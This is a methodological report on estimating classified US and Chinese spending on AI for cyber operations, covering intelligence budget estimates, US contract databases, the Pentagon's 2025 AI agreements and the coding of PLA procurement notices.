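Outsiders had few facts to work with. A 1996 commission published a chart of agency budgets without numbers. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that the Defense Mapping Agency, one of the agencies shown, had a public budget of $826 million, which gave a scale for the others. In Arms Control Wonk's *Mapping the Intelligence Budget* (2004), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis started from $6.2 billion for the satellite agency in 1996 and arrived at about $10 billion for 2004, when press estimates were nearer $7 billion. The chart covered only the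 agencies' relative sizes in 1996, so any estimate for a later year depended on an assumption about growth.

The other reference point comes from 1994, when a House committee mistakenly published parts of the intelligence budget. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported a breakdown based on that disclosure, with about $3 billion for the CIA. Hernandez's *Declassifying the CIA budget* cites the same figure from the Council on Foreign Relations. The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B ‘black budget’ for intelligence* puts the CIA's share at $4.8 billion in 2012 dollars, about the same amount after inflation, and adds that the NSA and the satellite agency both had larger budgets.

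That ranking helps explain why outsiders could be right about the NSA and wrong about the CIA. Anyone who put the NSA at $10 billion and assumed that the CIA was still smaller had to put the CIA below $10 billion. But after 2001 the CIA paid for secret prisons, armed drones and a much larger counterterrorism center, and its workforce grew from about 17,000 to 21,575 in a decade. According to the Pew Research Center (2013), its budget had grown 56 percent since 2004, about twice the growth in staff, so even a correct count of its employees would not have revealed how much its spending had increased.

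The size of the Pentagon's classified budget was a visible clue to hidden CIA spending. CSBA's *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (2009), from Todd Harrison's research group, took recent figures from the Pentagon's printed classified lines. For years before 2008, it used subtraction, then added programs with code names or meaningless titles. The Air Force's classified procurement request for 2010 alone was $17 billion, or 42 percent of its total procurement request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of the CIA's money was hidden in the defense budget, and this sum was large enough to hold all of it. But nothing public connected the sum to the CIA, and it could equally have been for satellites.

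An earlier estimate of the whole intelligence budget shows that even real leaked data can be misleading. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Document Suggests a Larger Intelligence Budget* (2007) describes how a writer recovered the numbers behind a chart in an official slide presentation, which seemed to show $42 billion in contracts for 2005. Since contractors reportedly received 70 percent of the budget, the total would be $60 billion. But the first official figure for the national program, for 2007, was only $43.5 billion, and contractors are unlikely to have received nearly all of a budget that size. The contracts may have included military intelligence, or the 70 percent may have been wrong.

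### Testing an old share on the CIA

The CIA's growth also shows how inaccurate an estimate based on old budget shares can be. NPR's *Secret U.S. Spy Budget Revealed* (2013) reported that the CIA's share of intelligence funding had risen from 11 percent in the 1994 disclosure to 28 percent. Applying the old 11 percent to the $52.6 billion total for 2013 gives an estimate of $5.8 billion. The actual request was $14.7 billion, 2.5 times as much.

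Some of that error comes from comparing different totals. The 1994 disclosure covered both national and military intelligence, and the Los Angeles Times put the tactical military part at about $10 billion. The $52.6 billion covers only the national program. *The U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a copy of the intelligence agencies' budget page, lists another $19.2 billion for the military program in 2013. The CIA's share of the combined total is about 20 percent, and applying the old share to that total gives an estimate of $7.9 billion, which is still only a little more than half the real figure.

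### Projecting GENIE's share to 2027

GENIE's $651.7 million was 1.2 percent of the national program's 2013 request. The same share of the 2027 request of $81.9 billion would be about $1.0 billion. This is a weak estimate, although it seems reasonable and compares requests for the same account.

A single year's share is poor evidence that the share stayed constant. The total request for 2013 was 2.4 percent below the 2012 level, so GENIE's share was about 1.18 percent in 2012 and rose to 1.24 percent in the 2013 request. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have doubled by 2027, and the estimate would be $2.0 billion. One year's change is also poor evidence for a 14-year trend.

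The figures for 2013 were also requests. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the national program, but sequestration, a set of automatic spending cuts, reduced that to $49.0 billion. GENIE's actual funding for 2013 is not public, but if it received its full request and was then cut by the same proportion, it had about $606 million, less than it spent in 2011.

Cyber Command has grown since 2013, when GENIE supplied it with access and tools. The 2027 request includes $1.3 billion in the command's own research budget for cyber weapons and related technology. Applying GENIE's 2013 share to today's intelligence program would give too high a figure if the command now pays for work that the NSA once did, and too low a figure if the NSA has expanded its own operations over the same period.

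The missions have changed too. Nearly 10 percent of GENIE's 2013 request, $62.5 million, was war funding for work on communications in Afghanistan and Pakistan and on terrorists' use of new technology. The intelligence agencies ranked terrorism as the leading threat at the time. A budget focused on competition with China would probably divide the money differently, even if the NSA kept the project's name.

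The CIA comparison suggests how large the error could be. With matching totals, the agency's old share was wrong by a factor of almost two after 19 years. A similar error in either direction would change the $1.0 billion figure to as little as about $0.5 billion or as much as $1.9 billion. One agency's history is not enough to establish that range as firm limits, and a single project can grow, shrink or disappear much faster than an agency.

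Estimating AI spending would also require assuming what share of the projected $1.0 billion is for AI. A 10 percent share gives about $100 million and a 50 percent share gives about $500 million, and there is no basis in the 2013 budget for choosing between them.

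## Searching US contract award databases

Contract records are newer than the 2013 leak and closer to actual spending than a budget request, because agencies create them when they commit money. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $800 million in total, but public records show only about $8.0 million in obligations, or 1 percent of that total. The Pentagon may never commit the other 99 percent, or may commit it through contracts that outsiders can't see.

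### The databases in 2026

Agencies have long reported their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). The General Services Administration (GSA) is moving FPDS piece by piece into a newer site, SAM.gov. The Treasury's site, USAspending.gov, lists the same contracts along with grants and loans. The Treasury also tries to link each award to a budget account.

GSA closed the main FPDS search page on February 24, 2026. SAM.gov is now the only authoritative place to search for federal contracts, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026). Unlike USAspending, SAM.gov requires a free account. It has more than 110 million contract records, according to slides from Technology Transformation Services (2026), a GSA unit, and now holds subcontract reports too.

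The move from FPDS to SAM.gov is not quite finished. For NASA's own awards, GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* still directs readers to the advanced search in FPDS or to a separate data bank. GSA has also replaced the feed that many programs used for downloading new FPDS records. GovSpend's *FPDS Sunset*, a notice from a company that sells contract data, gives July 31, 2026 as the feed's end date. A program that still relies on the feed will retrieve no new awards after that date, and an analyst could mistake the missing records for a sharp drop in spending.

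Commercial sites such as HigherGov copy the official records and are often easier to read. Each page is a snapshot, so an analyst should write down the "last modified" date along with the amount.

### Working through a search

The buying office is the best place to start, because every award number begins with its code. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is numbered HQ0883-25-9-0014. HQ0883 is the code for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), 25 is the fiscal year, 9 means an other transaction agreement, and 0014 is a serial number. In place of the 9, a C would mean an ordinary contract, a D would mean a parent contract, and an F would mean an order under a parent contract. The databases drop the hyphens, so the search term is HQ08832590014.

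A search for the office code also finds awards that got little attention. HigherGov's *HQ0883269E003*, for example, records a $2.0 million prototype agreement with the software company C3.ai from January 2026. The code is more reliable than the office's name because HigherGov files some agreements this office signed under the Office of the Secretary of Defense and others under "OUSD Research & Engineering".

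One office can sign a contract that another pays for, so the analyst should search by funding office as well as by awarding office. The codes for the two offices differ in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the record of the agreement with OpenAI. Someone who searched only for contracts signed by Cyber Command would miss any that another office signed on its behalf.

The next step is to search by vendor, which depends on legal names. CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official contract notice from the same day, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google and "AIQ Phase LLC" of San Francisco. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI, because the agreements have identical terms and consecutive numbers, but its HigherGov profile, *AIQ Phase*, doesn't mention xAI. An analyst who searched for "xAI" could miss the agreement. xAI has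 since become part of SpaceX, which adds another name to check. Once the analyst has identified a company, its twelve-character government identifier is a safer search term than its name.

Vendor totals include everything a company sells to the government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion in Pentagon work by nine AI firms in one year. It chose firms that had recent awards from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) or owned a large stake in a company that did. For a large technology company, the total can include ordinary cloud storage and office software.

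Product codes narrow the results but don't identify AI. All four AI agreements have the code DA10, which covers business software that the supplier runs as an online service. DA10 is useful when combined with the office code, but a search for DA10 alone returns payroll and scheduling software from across the government.

The next step is to search the description text for the AI terms and cyber tasks in the coding rule. Every match needs reading, because a search for "cyber" can also find contracts that cover much more. For example, the July 2025 notice includes a $172.4 million order to BAE Systems for engineering work "across air, space, and cyber". The Air Force obligated $9.3 million of it at the start, 92 percent from operation and maintenance funds rather than research funds.

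If an award is an order, the analyst opens its parent contract, which sets the general terms, and looks for other orders under it. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041* records a Navy order to Google worth up to $6.8 million, described only as "Enterprise cloud offerings". The parent contract is part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's shared arrangement for renting computing power. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214* records a $3.7 million order from another office under the same parent contract. Either order might pay for AI, but the records don't give enough detail to tell.

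Modifications are signed changes to an award, with numbers such as P00003 for the third. They add or remove money, or extend or end the work. Finally, there are subcontracts. Companies must report many of their direct subcontracts, but not the general supply agreements that serve several contracts at once, so a software license may not appear in the subcontract records.

### Adding up obligations without counting twice

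A typical record lists the obligated amount, a current value that adds work the agency has ordered but not fully funded, and a potential value that also adds every option the agency could still exercise. Only the obligated amount belongs in a spending total.

A contract's stated value can be far larger than the amount obligated when it is awarded. The July 2025 notice includes a $464.1 million contract for maintaining an air base, with $15,000 obligated on the day of the award. A $17 million Marine Corps contract in the same notice had nothing obligated, because all its money would come through later orders. A parent contract and its orders can also describe the same spending. Fortune (2024) reported that a Palantir contract for Maven, a military data system, could be worth $480 million over five years, while its only order at that point was for $70 million. Adding the two to get $550 million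 would count the order twice.

Several companies can also share one ceiling. AFRL's *Air Force Research Laboratory awards $950M contract for cyber capabilities* describes a single $950 million contract for five small businesses. If the office entered the full ceiling in each company's record, an analyst who added all five would get $4.75 billion.

To remove duplicates, the analyst keeps one row for each combination of parent number, order number and modification number. Rows with matching numbers are not always the same award, however. The July 2025 notice gives the contract number FA8137-25-D-0001 to both the $464.1 million air base contract and a $419.4 million contract with a different company. One of the two numbers is probably a misprint, and deleting either row as a duplicate would remove a real award.

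Each modification row usually lists the change in obligations, so the analyst adds up the changes. If an agency obligates $2 million, later adds $3 million and then takes back $1 million, the correct total is $4 million. Adding the running totals after each step ($2 million, $5 million and $4 million) would give $11 million.

### What happened to the four AI agreements

When OpenAI won its $200 million agreement in June 2025, the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million of that amount (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic, Google and xAI won agreements on the same terms a month later. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option on all four agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

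| Company | Agreement | Obligated | Potential value in the database | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $2.0 million | $1,999,999 | March 31, 2026 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $2.0 million | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $2.0 million | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $2.0 million | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |

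The amounts for the last three come from HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*. In all four records, the potential value, which should include every option, is about $2 million instead of the $200 million ceiling, which appears only in the Pentagon's announcements. An analyst who relied on that field would conclude that these agreements were tiny and already fully funded.

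The OpenAI record is the most informative because it is the newest. The Pentagon extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, although the work had grown considerably by then. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, accepting an expanded version of the agreement called P00003. The public record was last modified almost eight weeks later and still shows only the one-dollar increase.

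The Pentagon may not have committed any money for the larger scope by then. It may have paid through another contract, since an OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot could lead to a follow-on production agreement, which would have its own number. Or the money may be classified, because the expansion was part of a plan to put the companies' AI on secret networks. An analyst can check for a follow-on agreement by searching for new awards to the same vendor, but can't rule out a classified payment using public databases.

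The contract documents became public only through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and OpenAI maintains that it was an early draft. Until it is clear which version the parties signed, the text of that document is weak evidence of what the Pentagon bought.

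Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon but refused to let it use the company's tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labeled the company a supply chain risk, according to *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported a ruling for the company in August. But a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). By then the Pentagon was close to moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

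The August 2025 record predates all of this. A later modification might end the agreement and take back unspent money. That would appear as a negative obligation of at most $2.0 million, unless the Pentagon had added funds in the meantime.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The Miami Herald reported that the department didn't disclose what it was paying each company and that some formal contracts were still to come. These deals could cost far more than the 2025 prototypes, but an analyst has no amounts to add to a spending estimate.

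Little of the documented $8.0 million can be tied to AI cyber operations. The official description covers "warfighting and enterprise domains" and lists no cyber task. OpenAI listed "proactive cyber defense" among the possible uses of its agreement. The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Anthropic's Claude for cyber operations, among other work, until the end of February 2026. Under the coding rule, the low amount is zero and the high amount is about $4.0 million, the full obligations to OpenAI and Anthropic.

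The part about Claude is doubtful because Anthropic said its first federal deployments came more than a year before the 2025 agreement. Some of the cyber work may have been unrelated to this $2.0 million.

### AI for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. Google followed with Gemini at $0.47, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*, by the investment research firm Sacra, lists xAI's Grok at 42 cents per user for 18 months. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on their tools and pay more later.

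Under these offers, what an agency pays no longer reflects how much it uses. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to DW. The portal began with Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the other two additions in August 2026. A very large deployment like this could involve little money. At an invented price of 47 cents per person, 1.3 million users would have cost the Pentagon about $611,000, less than a third of what it obligated for a single prototype agreement.

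A one-dollar order may not appear in the databases, because agencies have to report contract actions only above the micro-purchase threshold, normally $15,000. A cyber unit could use a language model every day under a one-dollar offer and leave no contract record. The number of users or hours of computing would be a better measure of use, but agencies seldom publish these figures for cyber units.

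### A contract for offensive cyber work

Twenty, a startup in Arlington, Virginia, sells AI tools for breaking into computer networks and is unusual in advertising this openly. Its chief executive told Axios that the founders wanted "to industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that the startup, Twenty, signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in the summer of 2025. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) cites federal contracting records for a Cyber Command contract of up to $12.6 million and a separate $240,000 Navy research contract. The $12.6 million ceiling is well supported, although both accounts may rest on the same database entry. Because Bloomberg refers to "contracts" in the plural, its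 total may already include the Navy's $240,000, so the combined ceiling is between $12.6 million and $12.84 million.

Griffin's April 2026 article dates the contract to "this summer", which would lead a careless reader to search the wrong fiscal year. Bloomberg's November 2025 report shows that the contract dates from summer 2025.

Neither account gives the amount obligated, so the $12.6 million shouldn't be counted as obligations. If the command had initially obligated 1 percent, as CDAO did with the four AI companies, the amount would have been $126,000. It could also have been far more, since a small company may need money sooner than Google does. Adding up the obligations in the contract record's modifications is more reliable than guessing from other contracts.

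The company name "Twenty" is a poor search term because it matches any description that contains the number, and the company's other name, XX, is no better. Searching by the company's government identifier, with Cyber Command as the funding office, should find the right record.

Twenty signed its contract before fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, and that was the first year for which Cyber Command requested money for its AI project. The first payment must therefore have come from another part of the command's budget, such as its cyber weapons projects, or from the reconciliation act that became law in July 2025. The contract's ceiling is two and a half times the AI project's $5 million request for 2026. An analyst who counted only that project would have missed the best-known purchase of offensive AI tools.

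For the purpose column, "attack or espionage" is more accurate than "attack", because Bloomberg describes tools that help military hackers get into targeted networks.

Money from investors needs its own column, separate from contract awards. Twenty raised $38 million in 2025, in a round that included In-Q-Tel, an investment fund linked to the CIA, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. It raised another $100 million in June 2026. The two rounds total eleven times the reported ceiling of its Cyber Command contract, but almost all of the money is private. In-Q-Tel's share may come from the intelligence budget, but it won't appear as a contract with Twenty because it pays for equity. The company told reporters that it also has contracts with the intelligence community but declined to describe them.

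### What the databases leave out, and why

Classified contracts are the biggest omission. The reporting rule covers only what GSA calls "unclassified contract actions", so a classified contract of any value can be missing from the public systems. An agency can also split its work, buying software under an unclassified contract and adapting it to a target under a classified one. The public contract would then look like an ordinary purchase.

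The National Security Agency Act of 1959 exempts the NSA from laws that would require it to disclose its functions or activities, and a 1949 law gives the CIA a similar exemption. GAO, the congressional auditor, found 49 agencies that did not report to USAspending, 25 of them in the executive branch, with more than $5 billion in net outlays for fiscal 2022. That figure can't be used to estimate secret intelligence spending, since the CIA alone requested almost three times as much for 2013.

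The public databases also withhold the Pentagon's contract reports for 90 days so that adversaries can't track military operations through purchases. A search on December 5, 2026, would be complete only up to about September 6. It would miss the last weeks of the fiscal year, when agencies rush to commit money before it expires. A full count for fiscal 2026 isn't possible until December 29. The Pentagon's daily announcements don't have this delay, but in 2025 they covered only awards of $7.5 million or more.

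Agencies must enter a description of each purchase, but no rule requires them to explain the mission behind it. A description as short as "Frontier AI Google prototype" is enough. Fortune found that government records did not label the Maven contract as AI, even though it was worth up to $480 million. Tracing a contract back to its budget line can be just as hard. In data through March 2021, GAO found that agencies had entered the program activity as "Unknown/Other" for hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations.

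Purchases through a middleman are also hard to find. The reporting rule applies to the company that signs with the government, so if a unit buys Claude or ChatGPT from a reseller, the vendor field contains the reseller's name. Anthropic, for example, first reached many defense users through Palantir's software. If Palantir buys access to a model under a general supply agreement, there may be no subcontract report either.

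Other transaction agreements are poorly reported as well as poorly described. They fall outside the standard procurement regulation, and GAO found that agencies reported billions of dollars of them in different ways. GAO still listed this among the problems with USAspending in its 2026 Senate testimony. A March 2025 House bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 2069* (2025), would require agencies to report the agreements on USAspending. The problem matters more for AI than for most purchases because the Pentagon favors these agreements for new technology. All four 2025 AI deals used them, and the industry code in each record is "Not Reported".

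### Government-wide counts of AI contracts

For the Brookings Institution, Denford and colleagues tried to count all federal AI contracts by selecting new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. A headline based on the potential value would overstate committed spending almost thirteenfold.

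Obligations rose by 966 percent, or nearly elevenfold, from the previous count, but the comparison needs adjusting because that count covered only about 20 months and the new one covers about 30. Per month, obligations rose about sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million. Part of that increase may come from officials using the word "AI" more often.

The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of the contracts' potential value, but the study has no figure for cyber operations. Its keyword rule would include a chatbot for a personnel office and exclude an intrusion tool whose description mentions only "automation".

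CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used a smaller set of records to compare US and Chinese military purchases of AI. For the US half, it drew on procurement records that the Pentagon published between April and November 2020 and analyzed AI equipment, services and research in seven areas:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
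- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

The result was 300 contracts among 249 vendors. Of those vendors, 213 had exactly one contract, and these single contracts made up 71 percent of the total. Most of the vendors were small, specialized defense firms that an analyst would probably never think to search for, so a search that starts with a list of famous companies would probably miss them. Denford and colleagues found a similar pattern six years later, when 87 percent of firms had only one or two AI contracts.

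The CSET study is much less useful for measuring spending. It counts contracts, so a $50,000 study counts the same as a $50 million system. It covers eight months during a pandemic that disrupted suppliers, and it predates the military's adoption of large language models. Because it relies on published records, it leaves out classified purchases.

The study has no separate category for cyber operations. The closest of its seven areas is information and electronic warfare, which also covers work such as jamming radar. CSET also found that a significant number of records did not fit neatly into any of the areas. An AI tool for finding software flaws could be listed under information and electronic warfare, among the records that didn't fit, or missing from the data.

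## Finding and coding Chinese military tenders

Chinese military buyers post thousands of notices a month, but no single website has all of them, and outsiders can't open many of the ones they find. For *Harnessed Lightning*, the Chinese half of CSET's comparison, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices posted over eight months of 2020. About a quarter were marked "confidential" or "secret", and for those the dataset has little more than a title.

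### Where the PLA posts its purchases

The main public portal is the Military Procurement Network (军队采购网), where units buy ordinary goods, services and construction. The PLA opened a separate portal for weapons and equipment in January 2015. According to China Daily's *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015), the portal would publish new equipment needs mainly on the first working days of January and July.

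The weapons portal can list much larger projects than those in a typical notice. In August 2016 it listed research projects for the first time, more than 800 of them with 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million) in total funding, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016). The average was at most about 4.6 million yuan per project, compared with 1.7 million yuan for the AI contracts that CSET found in 2020.

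Where a tender notice appears depends mostly on whether the PLA treats the purchase as military equipment and on how secret the purchase is. Cyber tools are hard to classify. A firewall for an office network is an ordinary purchase, but a unit could reasonably class software for breaking into networks as a weapon. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* mentions 2024 regulations on competitive bidding for military equipment, so a change in the number of tenders since then may reflect those rules rather than a change in spending.

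Much military buying happens outside both portals. PLA service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues examined. State arms companies, theater commands and military research institutes awarded the rest. Some arms companies have their own purchasing sites. Norinco's membership agreement for its site, *中国兵器工业采购电子商务平台（阳光七采平台）会员服务协议* (2026), took effect on September 3, 2026.

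Civilian universities buy for defense work too. In *【试验场地使用及综合保障服务】采购需求*, Xi'an Jiaotong University offers up to 1.4 million yuan for the use of an urban test site at least five kilometers deep. Bidders need a secrecy qualification for weapons research, which is the main sign that the work is military.

The most sensitive purchases may never appear online. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that doing well on a public contract can give a company access to nonpublic or invitation-only ones. An analyst may therefore see a small trial and miss the larger order that follows.

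### What each kind of notice establishes

| Notice | Chinese term | What it establishes | Number in 2020 | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 需求 | A unit wants something | 5,620 | 52% |
| Tender | 公开招标 | A unit is asking for bids | 10,691 | 30% |
| Price inquiry | 询价 | A unit is asking for quotations | 12,931 | 5% |
| Single-source notice | 单一来源 | A unit has chosen a supplier without competition | 3,847 | 8% |
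| Award notice | 中标 | A bidder has won, sometimes at a stated price | 17,239 | 13% |
| Change or cancellation | 变更, 废标 | An earlier notice no longer holds as written | 2,845 | 25% |

Another 13,034 notices fit none of these types. Only award and single-source notices belong in a spending total, and even the purchases they announce can be cancelled, because rival companies have a period in which to protest. A total that ignores cancellations will include purchases that never happened.

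Buyers seem less likely to post the outcome of a classified purchase than of a public one. The 2020 data contain 83 public awards for every 100 public requests (requirements, tenders and inquiries), but only 37 classified awards for every 100 classified requests. The comparison is rough, since one purchase can produce several requests. Still, a missing award for a sensitive tender doesn't necessarily mean that the PLA dropped the project.

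(The study gives three different totals for public notices: 49,493, 49,913 and 45,868. The figures by type add up only to 49,913, so the percentages here use that one.)

### Collecting notices and removing duplicates

The first step is to save each notice on the day it is found, with its attachments, URL and the date. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 that are no longer online. Partly for that reason, it leaves out references to individual documents, so readers can't check its quotations against the originals.

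Gaps in a collection of notices can look like changes in spending. McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of notices from January through April 2023, so they compared only May through December of each year. Comparing full years would have overstated the growth.

Removing duplicates by text similarity alone can delete real purchases. In July 2025, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, posted two notices that have titles differing by two characters and open with nearly the same requirements. NUDT's *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示* (2025) is for upgrading a graduate admissions system and a cloud platform, while NUDT's *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025) is for teaching software.

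The opposite error is to count several notices for one purchase as separate purchases. Only some notices have a project number that links them. For the rest, the analyst has to match the buyer, title, items and dates. All the notices for one purchase should share a row in the spreadsheet, with a separate column for each stage.

### Searching in Chinese

The coding rule for US budgets also works here, but the search terms must be in Chinese. This is a starting list:

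| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| AI | 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), 机器学习 (machine learning), 深度学习 (deep learning), 神经网络 (neural network), 大模型 (large model) |
| Attack or espionage | 网络攻击 (network attack), 漏洞利用 (exploiting flaws), 渗透 (penetration) |
| Defense | 入侵检测 (intrusion detection), 态势感知 (situational awareness), 蜜罐 (honeypot, a decoy system) |
| Purpose unclear | 网络攻防 (network attack and defense), 漏洞挖掘 (finding flaws), 网络靶场 (cyber range, a practice network) |

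Names of AI models also help find tenders. The list McFaul and colleagues published includes Huawei's PanGu but not DeepSeek, which Chinese military buyers named in hundreds of later tenders.

The word 智能 ("intelligent") is the most likely to mislead, because sellers attach it to almost anything. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched public contract awards for 14 broad terms, including 智能, and got 523 matches. They read the matches and excluded 180 (34 percent), including "intelligent welding systems". The cheapest contract they kept was for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm at 9,000 yuan ($1,300). Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People’s Liberation Army* found 1,617 procurement titles since 2020 with 智能 or 智慧 ("smart"), some of them for building security. Under the coding rule, neither word is enough on its own to count a purchase as AI.

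"Network" (网络) is just as ambiguous. It is part of the Chinese term for a neural network, so a search for an AI term plus 网络 will match image recognition software unrelated to hacking. It can also mean a telephone system or the internet in general. One of the Ground Force's AI contracts in 2020 was for a "self-organized network intelligent packaging system" for bullets.

English translations can also mislead, because "intelligence" can stand for 智能 (as in AI) or 情报 (as in spying). A "threat intelligence" platform collects information about hackers and may not use AI. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the notes to its released dataset, warns that machine translation is especially poor at company, unit and product names. The safest practice is to search and code the Chinese text and use the translation only for reading.

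McFaul and colleagues used a more elaborate filter. They sorted titles with one list of AI terms and another of non-AI terms, had a language model judge each notice separately, and sent disagreements to a person. The design is sensible, but the lists suit a study of AI in general better than one of cyber operations. The AI list includes "software" and "data", while the non-AI list includes "equipment" (设备), "target range" (靶场) and 安全系统, which they translate as "safety system" but which also means "security system". A title about a cyber range or a network security system would therefore match the non-AI list, and no person would review the notice if the language model made the same mistake.

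Even a careful reader often can't tell whether a cyber purchase involves AI. Probasco and colleagues write that requests for running and securing networks seldom mentioned AI techniques, though most asked for large-scale data collection and analysis. They included doubtful cases because modern cyber tools often use AI. That is reasonable for a survey of what the PLA wants, but a spending estimate should count those cases as zero at the low end of its range.

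### From a code number to a buying unit

Many PLA units buy under a five-digit cover number that hides what they do. Recorded Future's *China’s PLA Unit 61419 Purchasing Foreign Antivirus Products, Likely for Exploitation* shows how to work out what one of these units does. The security company found six procurement documents from 2019 for foreign antivirus software, including products from McAfee, Kaspersky and Norton.

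All six tenders listed the same contact, a "Mr. Yu", and the same street address in Qingdao. A map showed a hotel there, with a walled compound behind it. A 2018 power cut notice listed the logistics department of Unit 61419 among the affected customers on that street. In 2011, researchers at the Project 2049 Institute had placed the unit's headquarters at the same address and identified the unit as a bureau for intercepting foreign communications.

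Each clue is weak, but they come from different kinds of records and agree. The address alone would not have been enough, because another unit, 61650, probably a subordinate office, also uses it. The spreadsheet should therefore have one column for the name or number in the notice and another for the analyst's identification, with the evidence and a level of confidence. Copying errors also matter. Recorded Future's article once has "61619" where it evidently means 61419.

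Knowing who bought the software doesn't establish why they bought it. Recorded Future concluded that the unit probably wanted the software to test its own malware or to find flaws it could exploit. Its main reasons were that the unit asked for English versions and that the government had excluded foreign antivirus products from official use in 2014. This is a good argument that the purpose was attack or espionage, but it is an inference, and the documents have no link to AI.

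The names to search for also depend on the date:

| Period | Main names for military cyber units |
|---|---|
| Until the end of 2015 | General Staff Third Department (总参三部) and Fourth Department (总参四部) |
| 2016 to April 2024 | Strategic Support Force (战略支援部队), especially its Network Systems Department (网络系统部) |
| Since April 2024 | Cyberspace Force (网络空间部队) |

In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among the Cyberspace Force, the Aerospace Force (军事航天部队) and the Information Support Force (信息支援部队). The old force awarded 65 AI contracts in the 2020 data, more than any other service branch. An analyst who kept searching for its name would find almost no purchases after the breakup.

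The Cyberspace Force inherited only part of the Strategic Support Force's work. The old force also bought satellite and weather systems, including a $1.1 million system for high-altitude images, and that work probably belongs to the Aerospace Force now. Analysts therefore need to sort old contracts by subject before comparing them with new ones. Universities, contact names and street addresses can help connect a unit's old and new names.

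### Prices and missing fields

CSET released its 343 AI contracts from 2020 as a table with ten fields. Seven come directly from the notices: the title, the purchasing organization, the type of notice, the full text, the publication date, a deadline and a project number. The researchers extracted the other three by hand where they could.

| Field | Filled in | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 331 | 12 (3%) |
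| End user | 232 | 111 (32%) |
| Contract value | 205 | 138 (40%) |

The organization that posts a notice is often a whole service branch, so if the end user is missing, an analyst can't tell which unit wanted the product. Between 82 and 205 of the 343 contracts have all three fields, depending on how much the gaps overlap. An analyst who wants to know who bought what from whom, and for how much, may be able to use only a quarter of the data.

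Missing prices have become less common. McFaul and colleagues found a price in 2,090 of their 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, leaving 27 percent without one. Coders should leave missing prices blank, because entering zero would lower the average.

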